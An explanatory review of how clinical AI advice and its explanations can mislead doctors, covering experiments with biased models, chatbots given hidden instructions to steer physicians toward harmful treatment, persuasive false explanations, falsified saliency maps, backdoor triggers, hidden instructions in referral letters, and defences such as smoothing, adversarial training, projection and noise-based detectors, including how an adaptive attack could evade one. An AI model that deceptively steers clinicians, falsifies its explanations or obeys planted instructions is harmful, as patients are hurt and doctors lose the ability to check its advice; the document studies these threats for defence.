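*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI advice, to measure baseline accuracy. Three came with estimates from a standard model and three with estimates from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with each estimate and 231 to see the estimates alone.

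The biased models followed crude rules. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the team's university, describes one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, while its estimates for the other two diagnoses stayed normal, according to a copy of the trial registration on Syfrah. The heat maps partly revealed these rules. For patients over 80, they highlighted signs such as low bone density, which suggests old age but not pneumonia.

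| What participants saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have had no effect, or they may have prevented nearly two-thirds of the loss. Participants who saw them still did clearly worse than they had done without AI.

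Many participants may not have known what to look for. Two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A doctor who doesn't know that a model can estimate age from bones has no reason to be alarmed by a highlighted rib. The ribs also overlap the lungs on a frontal X-ray, so a coarse patch of colour over bone may look like one over lung.

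Even with an unbiased model, heat maps may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy, but these ratings don't show whether the clinicians made better decisions.

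Other evidence favours explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists made more accurate diagnoses with explained predictions than with predictions alone. The improvement was unrelated to their experience. However, average accuracy can rise because doctors accept correct advice more readily, so a higher average doesn't show that they catch more of the AI's errors. Jabbour and colleagues' design is more informative here because it separates good advice from bad.

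### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Training should help if the main problem were that doctors don't know how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

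Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the team had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants chose to use the recommendations.

Three physicians marked the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

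These averages understate the harm on the flawed cases, because they include three cases with correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the drop on the others was about

$$2 \times 14 = 28 \text{ percentage points}$$

However, the comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice, and the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement, wrongly describes that group as unassisted. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented some errors. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training still missed many errors. KAUST also mentions an earlier trial in which AI-literacy training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. Training may therefore help doctors make better use of good advice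 without fully protecting them from bad advice.

### A model with instructions to cause harm

The planted errors in that trial were fixed text, but a chatbot instructed to mislead can respond to what the doctor writes. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions, and they made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field.

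Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. The model had instructions to steer the physician towards harmful options in one condition and correct options in the other. A panel decided by consensus which options were harmful and which were correct. Across both conditions, the team analysed 2,485 decisions that the model had tried to influence.

| Outcome | Harmful instructions | Correct instructions |
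|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 49% | 2% |
| Correct decisions | 25% | 83% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 190 of 225 | 21 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience did not clearly protect against harmful decisions. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something odd, but too late or without concluding that they should reject the advice. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

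Harmful decisions were not spread evenly. Each physician made about eleven of the analysed decisions, so perhaps five or six with the harmful version. If each of these had carried an independent 49 per cent risk, the share of physicians who avoided harm throughout would have been about

$$0.51^{5.5} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 per cent. The actual share was 35 of 225, or 16 per cent. Some physicians were therefore probably harder to steer than others, or had cases that left the model less room to mislead them. Finding out what protected them would be useful, since experience doesn't seem to explain it.

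The study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. The physicians worked on case descriptions, where a mistake harms nobody and no colleague can object. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic set-up, in which physicians examined a mannequin and a nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs for simulated patients with sepsis. The 2 per cent rate also comes from physicians using a model that steered them towards the right answer, so it isn't the rate for physicians working alone.

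Barrit and colleagues tested a whole dialogue, in which the model could choose which facts to raise, recommend an option and answer objections, as well as give reasons. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. It does show that a doctor's expertise and final authority over the decision are weak protection against a vendor or intruder who controls a chatbot's hidden instructions.

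### Which explanations make a wrong answer convincing

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of explanations alone. In its scenario, the attacker can't change the question or the model's answer but controls how the explanation presents that answer. The attacker could do this by changing the prompt that generates explanations or by intercepting the text before it reaches the user's screen.

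They measured success with what they call the trust miscalibration gap. Let $T(u, q, e)$ be the trust, from 1 to 7, that user $u$ places in the answer to question $q$ after reading explanation $e$. The gap for a framing $s$ is

$$\Delta T(q, s) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u, q, e_B(q))\big]$$

where $e_A$ is the attacker's explanation, $e_B$ is a benign one and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. In the experiment, the attacker's explanation defended a wrong answer and the benign one a right answer. Users who could always tell the difference would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero is already a bad sign, because it means that they trust wrong answers as much as right ones.

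The 205 participants came from a US university and Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant rated 40 answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, and 30 of the answers were wrong. A language model had written an explanation of two to five sentences for each answer. Fan and colleagues varied the explanations' type of reasoning, evidence, tone and presentation.

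In about 65 per cent of ratings, participants said the explanation was the main reason for their score. In those ratings, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right answers 4.59, a difference that could be chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge instead, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right answers 5.76. The paper emphasises the first result, but across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, mainly when they knew something about the subject.

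The most effective explanations resembled the writing of a careful expert. The largest gap, 0.91, came from step-by-step reasoning with citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well than neutrality. The ranking of individual combinations is less certain than these broad patterns. There were 126 combinations (seven types of reasoning, three of evidence, three tones and two formats), so each would have had only about 49 ratings of wrong answers if the team spread them evenly, and a few will rank highest partly by luck.

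Results also differed by subject:

| Subject | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in such subjects can sound factual and authoritative, whereas readers can spot a gap in a logical argument. Participants also trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions, but on easy questions the trust scores were 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones.

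The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the error, because the benign explanations accompanied right answers. To measure the effect of framing alone, the team would have to compare a persuasive explanation with a plain one for the same wrong answer. The team also discarded the explanations that a language model rated least trustworthy, which made the attack look stronger. Participants rated their trust but made no decision that depended on it.

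Few of these participants knew enough to check a medical claim themselves, and Fan and colleagues caution that professionals may react differently. People who relied on their own knowledge did better, which suggests that a cardiologist would be harder to mislead about the heart. A general practitioner diagnosing a rare skin disease may be more like the study's participants.

### How much medical knowledge protects

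Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both the public and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, first or second with the help of a model. Each person saw twelve images, and the model was right about ten of them. The team randomly gave participants one of four kinds of help, and their accuracy changed as follows:

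| Help from the model | Change when the model was right (points) | Change when the model was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of images on which the model is right, the two effects cancel when

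$$4.8\,p = 6.5\,(1 - p), \qquad p \approx 0.58$$

The model in the study was right 83 per cent of the time, so the explanations helped overall. If an attacker made the model wrong on more than about 42 per cent of images, the same explanations would do net harm, assuming people reacted to them as before.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed photographs of a much wider range of skin diseases. Correct advice helped them a lot and wrong advice made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall", but these physicians had little accuracy to lose, because their first diagnosis without help was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy started at 73.0 per cent and fell by 11.3 percentage points with a biased model.

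The comparison with 320 medical students doing the same task is somewhat better evidence, because the students were more likely to be "deferential". Xu and colleagues used this term for anyone who was right only on cases where the AI was right. That would include someone who ignored the advice but didn't know the answer, so the measure partly reflects lack of skill, which helps explain why deferential physicians had been less accurate before they saw any advice. The physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study worked in their own field and still followed harmful advice about half the time, which suggests that expertise protects less than the dermatology study implies.

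Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. But in the preprint, the 8.1-point difference between predictions alone and written explanations was not statistically significant. Physicians' confidence was also more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.494) than when they had no AI (0.084). This is a benefit because a doctor who knows when to be unsure is more likely to ask a colleague.

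### Seeing the advice first, and other changes to the interface

A doctor who sees the model's answer first may look for signs that support it, so Xu and colleagues also randomised the order. In half of the design, participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the model's help. In the other half, they started with the model's help and then reconsidered their diagnosis with that help hidden.

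Showing the AI advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy for either lay people or physicians. The paper's case against doing so rests mainly on deference. Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share was 19.0 points higher, and the main text gives no significance test. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, so each group had about 19 people and 19 points amounts to three or four of them. Columbia DBMI's account describes the effect on physicians much more confidently than these numbers justify.

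Asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's output seems sensible. It takes some time, but a hospital could then count how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Xu and colleagues also suggest asking for a second human opinion whenever the AI's advice greatly changes the first assessment, though they didn't test this.

Other changes aim to make doctors question the advice as they read it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that combines a baseline accuracy figure, which anchors physicians' expectations, with a colour on each recommendation to indicate confidence. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the trial under the same title. It planned to enrol 50 participants, use ChatGPT-5.1 and include some wrong recommendations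 among those shown to physicians.

Colours of this kind could help with unintentional errors if the model is less confident when it is wrong. They are a poor defence against tampering, because an attacked model can be confidently wrong, as Finlayson and colleagues' classifiers were, and a vendor who controls the advice can probably control the colour too. Fan and colleagues propose having software check every number and citation in an explanation and label those it can't verify. This would weaken the framing that worked best in their experiment, but they haven't tested the check. It also wouldn't catch an explanation that cites real studies selectively.

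### Doctors and falsified explanations

None of these studies measured how doctors diagnose when shown an adversarially altered saliency map. Jabbour and colleagues biased the model but did not alter its saliency maps. In Zhang and colleagues' study, radiologists failed to pick out altered chest X-rays, but they saw no saliency maps and made no diagnoses.

The closest experiment is in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation listed how much each patient feature contributed to the dose, but the team had shuffled the contributions among the features. Experts checked that none of the resulting combinations could be true of a rare patient. The clinicians didn't know that the explanations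 were false.

This set-up tests whether doctors notice nonsensical explanations. Someone falsifying an explanation would choose one that made medical sense, so even clinicians who reject every shuffled list might accept a well-made fake. A closer test would give radiologists scans altered by a cover-up attack, showing half of them only the false diagnosis and the other half the nearly unchanged heat map as well. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study followed a biased model even when its map highlighted irrelevant bone, and a map that still highlights the right part of the lung would give radiologists less reason to object.

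## Technical defences and what they cost

Doctors often miss signs that a model is misleading, so developers and hospitals need technical ways to prevent or detect falsified explanations. Each available method works against only some manipulations. Making the heat map more stable doesn't help when a manipulation changes the diagnosis but barely changes the map. A vendor can also train a model to produce false maps, and making the diagnosis harder to change doesn't prevent that.

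### Smoothing the explanation

Gradient maps swing when a network's contours bend sharply, so one defence is to round off the bends. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. This response has a kink at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

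The curve almost matches the ReLU when $\beta$ is large and bends gradually when $\beta$ is small. Moving a distance $d$ along a contour provably changes the rescaled gradient by at most $\beta C d$, where $C$ depends on the network's weights, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a tighter limit.

The hospital keeps the original network for diagnosis and uses the softplus copy, with $\beta$ around 1, only to compute explanations. When the team lowered $\beta$ for manipulated photographs, they recovered the original maps for every explanation method they tried. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but the team found this map substantially harder to manipulate.

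SmoothGrad, which averages explanation maps over noisy copies of the image, has a similar effect to the softplus method. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods agree exactly for a network with one layer and the right kind of noise, and found that their maps look alike for deeper networks. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus method needs one.

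The earlier ripple model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + a\sin(x_2/a^2)$ with $a = 0.01$, shows what averaging does to the misleading gradient of 100 for $x_2$ at $x_2 = 0$. If we add normally distributed noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x_2$ and average, the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}(x_1, x_2 + \xi)\right] = \frac{1}{a}\cos\!\left(\frac{x_2}{a^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{2a^4}\right)$$

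With $\sigma = 0.0005$, the last factor is $\exp(-12.5)$, or about 0.0000037. The gradient for $x_2$ falls from 100 to under 0.0004, and the gradient for $x_1$ stays at 1.

That is the exact average, which software can only estimate. With 50 noisy copies, the estimate for $x_2$ would typically be off by about $100/\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 10$, so $x_2$ could still look ten times as important as $x_1$. Few real networks are likely to have such an extreme ripple, but averaging a small number of copies can leave much of the problem in place.

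Smoothing also makes explanations less faithful to the model. The averaged gradient is the gradient of an averaged function, which is not the function the hospital runs. Suppose the ripple model reports disease above 0.5, and a patient has $x_1 = 0.495$. If $x_2$ is at the top of a ripple, the output is 0.505 and the model reports disease. The ripple changed the diagnosis, but the smoothed explanation assigns almost no importance to $x_2$. The softplus copy also differs from the model the hospital runs. With $\beta = 1$, a unit whose input is 0 outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such differences can build up over many layers. A hospital should at least check that the copy gives the same diagnoses as the original.

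Smoothing doesn't stop a determined attacker either. In Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, SmoothGrad did not prevent explanation attacks or cover-ups. It also fails against a vendor who gives an unused corner pixel a constant slope of 100, because averaging a constant slope leaves it unchanged.

### Training the model for stable explanations

Tang, Liu and colleagues object in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2022) that early explanation attacks already succeeded on softplus networks. This objection is strong only if those networks had a small $\beta$, because a large $\beta$ leaves the contours nearly as sharp as before. Their alternative, ATEX, changes the model itself, so the explanation describes the network the hospital runs.

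ATEX starts with a trained model $f$ and trains a new model $g$ to imitate it. For each training image $x$, it makes extra images in two steps. It moves $x$ a short way along the direction of its explanation, which gives $x^i$, and then moves $x^i$ at right angles to that direction, which gives $x^p$. The training program minimises

$$L\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p} L\big(g(x^p), f(x^i)\big)$$

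where $L$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra images. The second term teaches $g$ that a sideways step should leave the output alone. If $g$ learned this perfectly, its output near $x$ would depend on a single direction, and its gradient would always point along that direction.

The team tested ATEX on small images of clothes and handwritten digits. They compared it with a network trained with softplus units and with a more direct method that penalises changes in the explanation during training. The table shows how well the ranking of pixels survived the strongest attacks they tried, where 1 means no change:

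| Images and aim of the attack | ATEX | Softplus network | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, hide the important pixels | 0.686 | 0.536 | 0.655 |
| Clothes, highlight a random square | 0.700 | 0.540 | 0.693 |
| Digits, hide the important pixels | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.755 |
| Digits, highlight a random square | 0.785 | 0.708 | 0.759 |

ATEX was only slightly better than the direct penalty, but took 1.2 seconds per batch of images instead of 6.1. Accuracy on images of clothes fell from about 88.5 to 87 per cent as the team trained against larger alterations, while accuracy on digits did not change. The comparison with softplus is less informative, because Dombrowski and colleagues smooth only the explanation and can choose a smaller $\beta$ for it.

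These images have 784 pixels, while a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 has 50,176. Random sideways steps during training would cover a much smaller share of the possible directions on the X-ray, so the results may not carry over. ATEX also needs the cooperation of whoever trains the model, since a hospital can't apply it to a finished product, and a dishonest vendor wouldn't cooperate.

### Adversarial training

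A cover-up has to change the prediction, so a model whose predictions are hard to change resists it whatever the heat map does. Adversarial training is the usual way to build such a model. At each step, a program searches for the small alteration $\delta$ that makes the model's error largest, and then adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_w \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

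Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, adapted five adversarially robust image networks and one ordinary network to detect fractures on X-rays by training only a new final layer on 9,246 images. They attacked the 506 test images by changing each pixel by at most four grey levels out of 255. Surgeons marked the fractures on 69 images, and the team measured how many of the marked points fell within the brightest 15 per cent of each gradient map.

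| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Marked points in brightest 15% of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 59.1% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 48.0% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 60.9% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| Ordinary network | 93.5% | 0% | 25.8% |

Robustness does not appear to reduce accuracy here, since every robust network was also more accurate on unaltered images. But the networks differ in design as well as training, and the ordinary one is an older type, so a fair test would train the same network both ways. The test set also contained rotated and duplicated images, which the team removed before the surgeons marked the fractures but not before measuring accuracy, so the accuracy figures rest on fewer than 506 independent cases.

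The robust networks' maps were closer to the fractures, but that does not show that the maps reflect how the networks made their predictions. Najafi and colleagues also did not test the maps against attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) describes attacks on cybersecurity models as a double threat, to the predictions and to the SHAP explanations. A hospital would also need to test both its models' predictions and their explanations against attack.

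In a smaller experiment on skin lesions, adversarial training did reduce accuracy. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained the same network with and without adversarial training on 2,400 photographs of melanoma and two harmless conditions. Retraining the later layers of the adversarially trained version on ordinary images recovered about three percentage points of accuracy, but it remained less accurate than the standard network. This retraining might also undo some of the protection against attacks.

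Their robust networks produced sharper maps that lay mostly on the lesion, as judged by eye, though some maps still highlighted irrelevant features such as hairs or dark regions. Networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the training images, gave noticeably different maps. Changing the size of the alterations the networks were trained against also changed the maps noticeably, and the team suggests that the best size may vary from image to image. A developer who followed that suggestion would be choosing the clearest-looking map from several, and a vendor could do the same to mislead.

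### Removing the part of the explanation that the data leave free

A vendor can falsify a gradient map because accurate predictions don't determine a model's slopes off the data manifold. Anders and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the explanation that lies along the manifold. If $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in which real data near the patient vary, and $h$ is the original explanation, the projected explanation is

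$$\hat{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (q_i \cdot h)\, q_i$$

Two models that agree on all real data must have the same slopes along the manifold, so their projected gradient maps are identical.

The biased bank's weights of 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes show the effect. Because taxes always equal 0.4 times income, real applicants can vary in only two directions, gender and income with its matching taxes. The second direction is $(0, 1, 0.4)$ divided by its length, $\sqrt{1.16}$. The projected weight on income is

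$$\frac{400.1 - 0.4 \times 1{,}000}{1.16} \approx 0.086$$

and the weight on taxes is 0.4 times that, or 0.034. Gender keeps its 0.9 and is again by far the largest.

For images, nobody knows the directions in advance, so Anders and colleagues estimated them in two ways. The first method finds the training images most similar to the one in question and fits a flat surface through them. This worked for digits and clothes, but images in a collection of small colour photographs had too few close neighbours. For those, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, and used the directions in which the rebuilt image can change. That took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger photographs, which are still smaller than full-size scans.

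They also trained a model to falsify the projected maps directly. On images of clothes, these maps were considerably harder to falsify than ordinary ones.

Projection has further problems with patient data. Someone with a rare disease has few similar patients in the training data, so a surface fitted through healthy neighbours could leave out the direction that marks the disease. The projected map would then hide a sound reason for the diagnosis. Yes-or-no entries in a health record do not vary smoothly, so they have no slope to project. A vendor that supplies the training data or the autoencoder can also influence the projection.

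Projection can also hide a backdoor. If no scan in the hospital's own data contains the trigger, the trigger's direction lies off the data manifold, and projection removes any sign that the model responds to it. An auditor would do better to compare the maps from before and after projection and investigate why they differ.

For LIME and SHAP, the equivalent defence is to keep the altered copies realistic. *VARSHAP* (2025) presents a variant of SHAP that keeps altered features close to the patient's own values. It suggests that constraining the alterations further might make attacks harder, but leaves this to future work. Rawal and colleagues' method avoids unrealistic copies by using only real records.

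### Limits on clinically possible values

Health records allow a simpler defence, because doctors know roughly what values a patient can have. Winsorization clips extreme values. If $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the lowest and highest values allowed for feature $j$, the model receives

$$\tilde{x}_j = \min\big(\max(x_j,\, l_j),\, u_j\big)$$

With an upper limit of 250 for blood glucose, for example, an entry of 400 would reach the model as 250.

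Karikari compared winsorization with adversarial training in a 2026 study of three models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted diabetes, and two logistic regressions predicted heart disease and stroke. The attacks had to keep the patient's values clinically plausible. Successful attacks changed inputs that were easy to alter rather than those that mattered most to the model overall. Similarly, a hospital would sooner change a diagnosis code than a laboratory result. In the diabetes model, successful attacks also changed which feature SHAP ranked first.

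Winsorization protected the logistic regressions only when the attack pushed values to the limits. It failed completely on the random forest, where the attack made small changes to several values. Lowering glucose by 6, body mass index by 1 and blood pressure by 4 keeps every entry within its normal range, so there is nothing to clip. Adversarial training stopped all the tested attacks on all three models, and steering the explanation afterwards was very difficult. But the study used one attack method for each type of model, and a different method might still work.

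*Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes LAVA, another attack that limits alone would probably not stop. It uses saliency scores to alter few entries in a health record and to avoid those an expert would easily notice. LAVA cut one model's accuracy from 50 to 8 per cent.

Clipping also has a medical drawback. Some patients really do have a glucose of 400, and they are among the most seriously ill. After clipping, the model can't distinguish them from patients at 250. Displaying a warning and having staff confirm the value would keep the information but take a little staff time.

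### Detecting altered images

A hospital can also screen incoming scans without changing the model. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, do this by adding faint random noise. They reason that an adversarial alteration is a finely tuned pattern, so noise should disrupt it while leaving the anatomy recognisable. Their method adds noise to the scan eight times, takes the median change in the prediction, and raises an alarm if that change exceeds twice the standard deviation that the same noise causes in clean scans.

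The detector was tested on children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans, with three networks and four kinds of attack. On average, it detected 94.8 per cent of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of clean ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7 per cent, for a simple one-step attack on retinal photographs.

These averages exclude images that the network had misclassified before the attack and attacks that failed to change the prediction. When the team included failed attacks for one chest X-ray network, the method detected 93.8 per cent of attacks on images the network had originally classified correctly, and 86.1 per cent across the whole test set. Excluding failed attacks is partly defensible because they do not harm the diagnosis. But an explanation attack also leaves the prediction unchanged, so this method has nothing to detect.

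The false alarms matter because altered scans are probably rare. If someone had altered one scan in 10,000, the hospital would get about 316 false alarms for every altered scan it caught.

The paper's conclusion cites "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one designed with the detector in mind. The paper doesn't test any such attack, and a linear model is enough to show that the claim can't hold in general. In the earlier linear model, with 50,176 pixel weights of 0.001 or −0.001, shifting every pixel by 0.01 raised the score by 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the strength the team recommends, is three times as large at each pixel, but its ups and downs mostly cancel. It changes the score by only about

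$$0.001 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{50{,}176} \approx 0.007$$

The noise changes clean scans just as much, so the detector can't tell them apart from the altered one.

Real networks aren't linear, and the noise did disrupt the attacks in the experiments. Part of the reason may be that the attacks stopped as soon as the label changed. This left each image close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can push it back. An attacker could continue further past the boundary, or look for an alteration that works on average over noisy copies:

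$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[L\big(f(x' + \eta),\, y'\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the detector's noise and $y'$ the wanted diagnosis. This might require a larger, more visible change, so the detector could still make attacks harder. Elsewhere the paper makes a more modest claim, that the method is as resistant as it is difficult to create an attack that survives noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also concede that it copes less well with added patches, but say that these are easy to see on a scan. That is little comfort if an insurer's software processes the image and no radiologist looks at it.

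According to a summary of work by Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), *Clinical AI systems fail on tiny perturbations and non-English languages*, Gaussian smoothing and voting among several models gave no protection to a 121-layer chest X-ray network.

A detector that looks for unusual explanations instead could catch an attacker who ignored the explanation, but not a cover-up.

### Models that people can read

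A developer can avoid many of these problems by building a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). A post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so an explanation simple enough to read must be wrong in some cases, and the doctor doesn't know which. With a short scoring formula or a small decision tree, the explanation is the rule the model uses, so the first premise of the safeguard argument holds automatically.

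*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a readable model for predicting death from pneumonia that had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data had done better because hospitals treated them more intensively, so using the model to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The developers could see the asthma term and remove it. An opaque model could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

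Whether readable models are less accurate depends on the data. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression, a readable method, with other machine-learning methods for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no average difference in AUROC. The other methods looked better only in comparisons with a high risk of bias. This is good evidence that readable models can be as accurate as others on tables of named measurements. It doesn't apply to scans, where no one has a short rule over pixels that is as accurate as a deep network. Some image models first detect named signs, such as an enlarged heart, and then combine them in a readable formula, but the network that detects the signs remains opaque and an attacker can target it.

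Readable models can be manipulated too. The bank's model is a logistic regression, and its bar chart of features still hid the discrimination. A vendor can also replace insurance status with a correlated variable, such as hospital type, and the formula will look harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the correlation.

Readability doesn't protect against false inputs either, as the attacks on Karikari's two logistic regressions show. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value relative to the average patient is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If someone falsifies the blood pressure, its SHAP value changes to match, and the doctor gets a faithful explanation of a calculation based on false data. Publishing the formula helps people who want to game the model as well as auditors who check for gaming.

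### Misleading text, and the defences compared

These methods mostly don't apply to the reasons that language models write, because there is no separate explanation formula for a developer to smooth or project. The nearest equivalent of adversarial training is further training on bad requests, which helped Chen and colleagues' models reject nearly all the illogical requests about drugs. Adding noise also weakened Ghosh and colleagues' image attack on written diagnoses. Neither result shows that the written reasons became more faithful.

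A hospital can also restrict what the model receives. If software passes on only coded fields, such as allergies and laboratory values, a hidden instruction in a referral letter can't reach the model. Someone could still enter a false allergy, and the model wouldn't receive whatever the doctor had explained in the letter.

| Defence | Input manipulation | Model manipulation | Misleading text | Main cost |
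|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Weakens explanation attacks, not cover-ups | Little effect on constant false slopes | None | Describes a smoothed function, not the deployed model |
| ATEX | Weakens explanation attacks on small images | None if the vendor is dishonest | None | Retraining, sometimes lower accuracy |
| Adversarial training | Makes predictions harder to change, which hinders cover-ups | None if the vendor is dishonest | Similar training reduces compliance with bad requests | Slower training, often lower accuracy |
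| Manifold projection | Not tested | Removes false slopes off the manifold | None | Hard to estimate for patient data, can hide a trigger |
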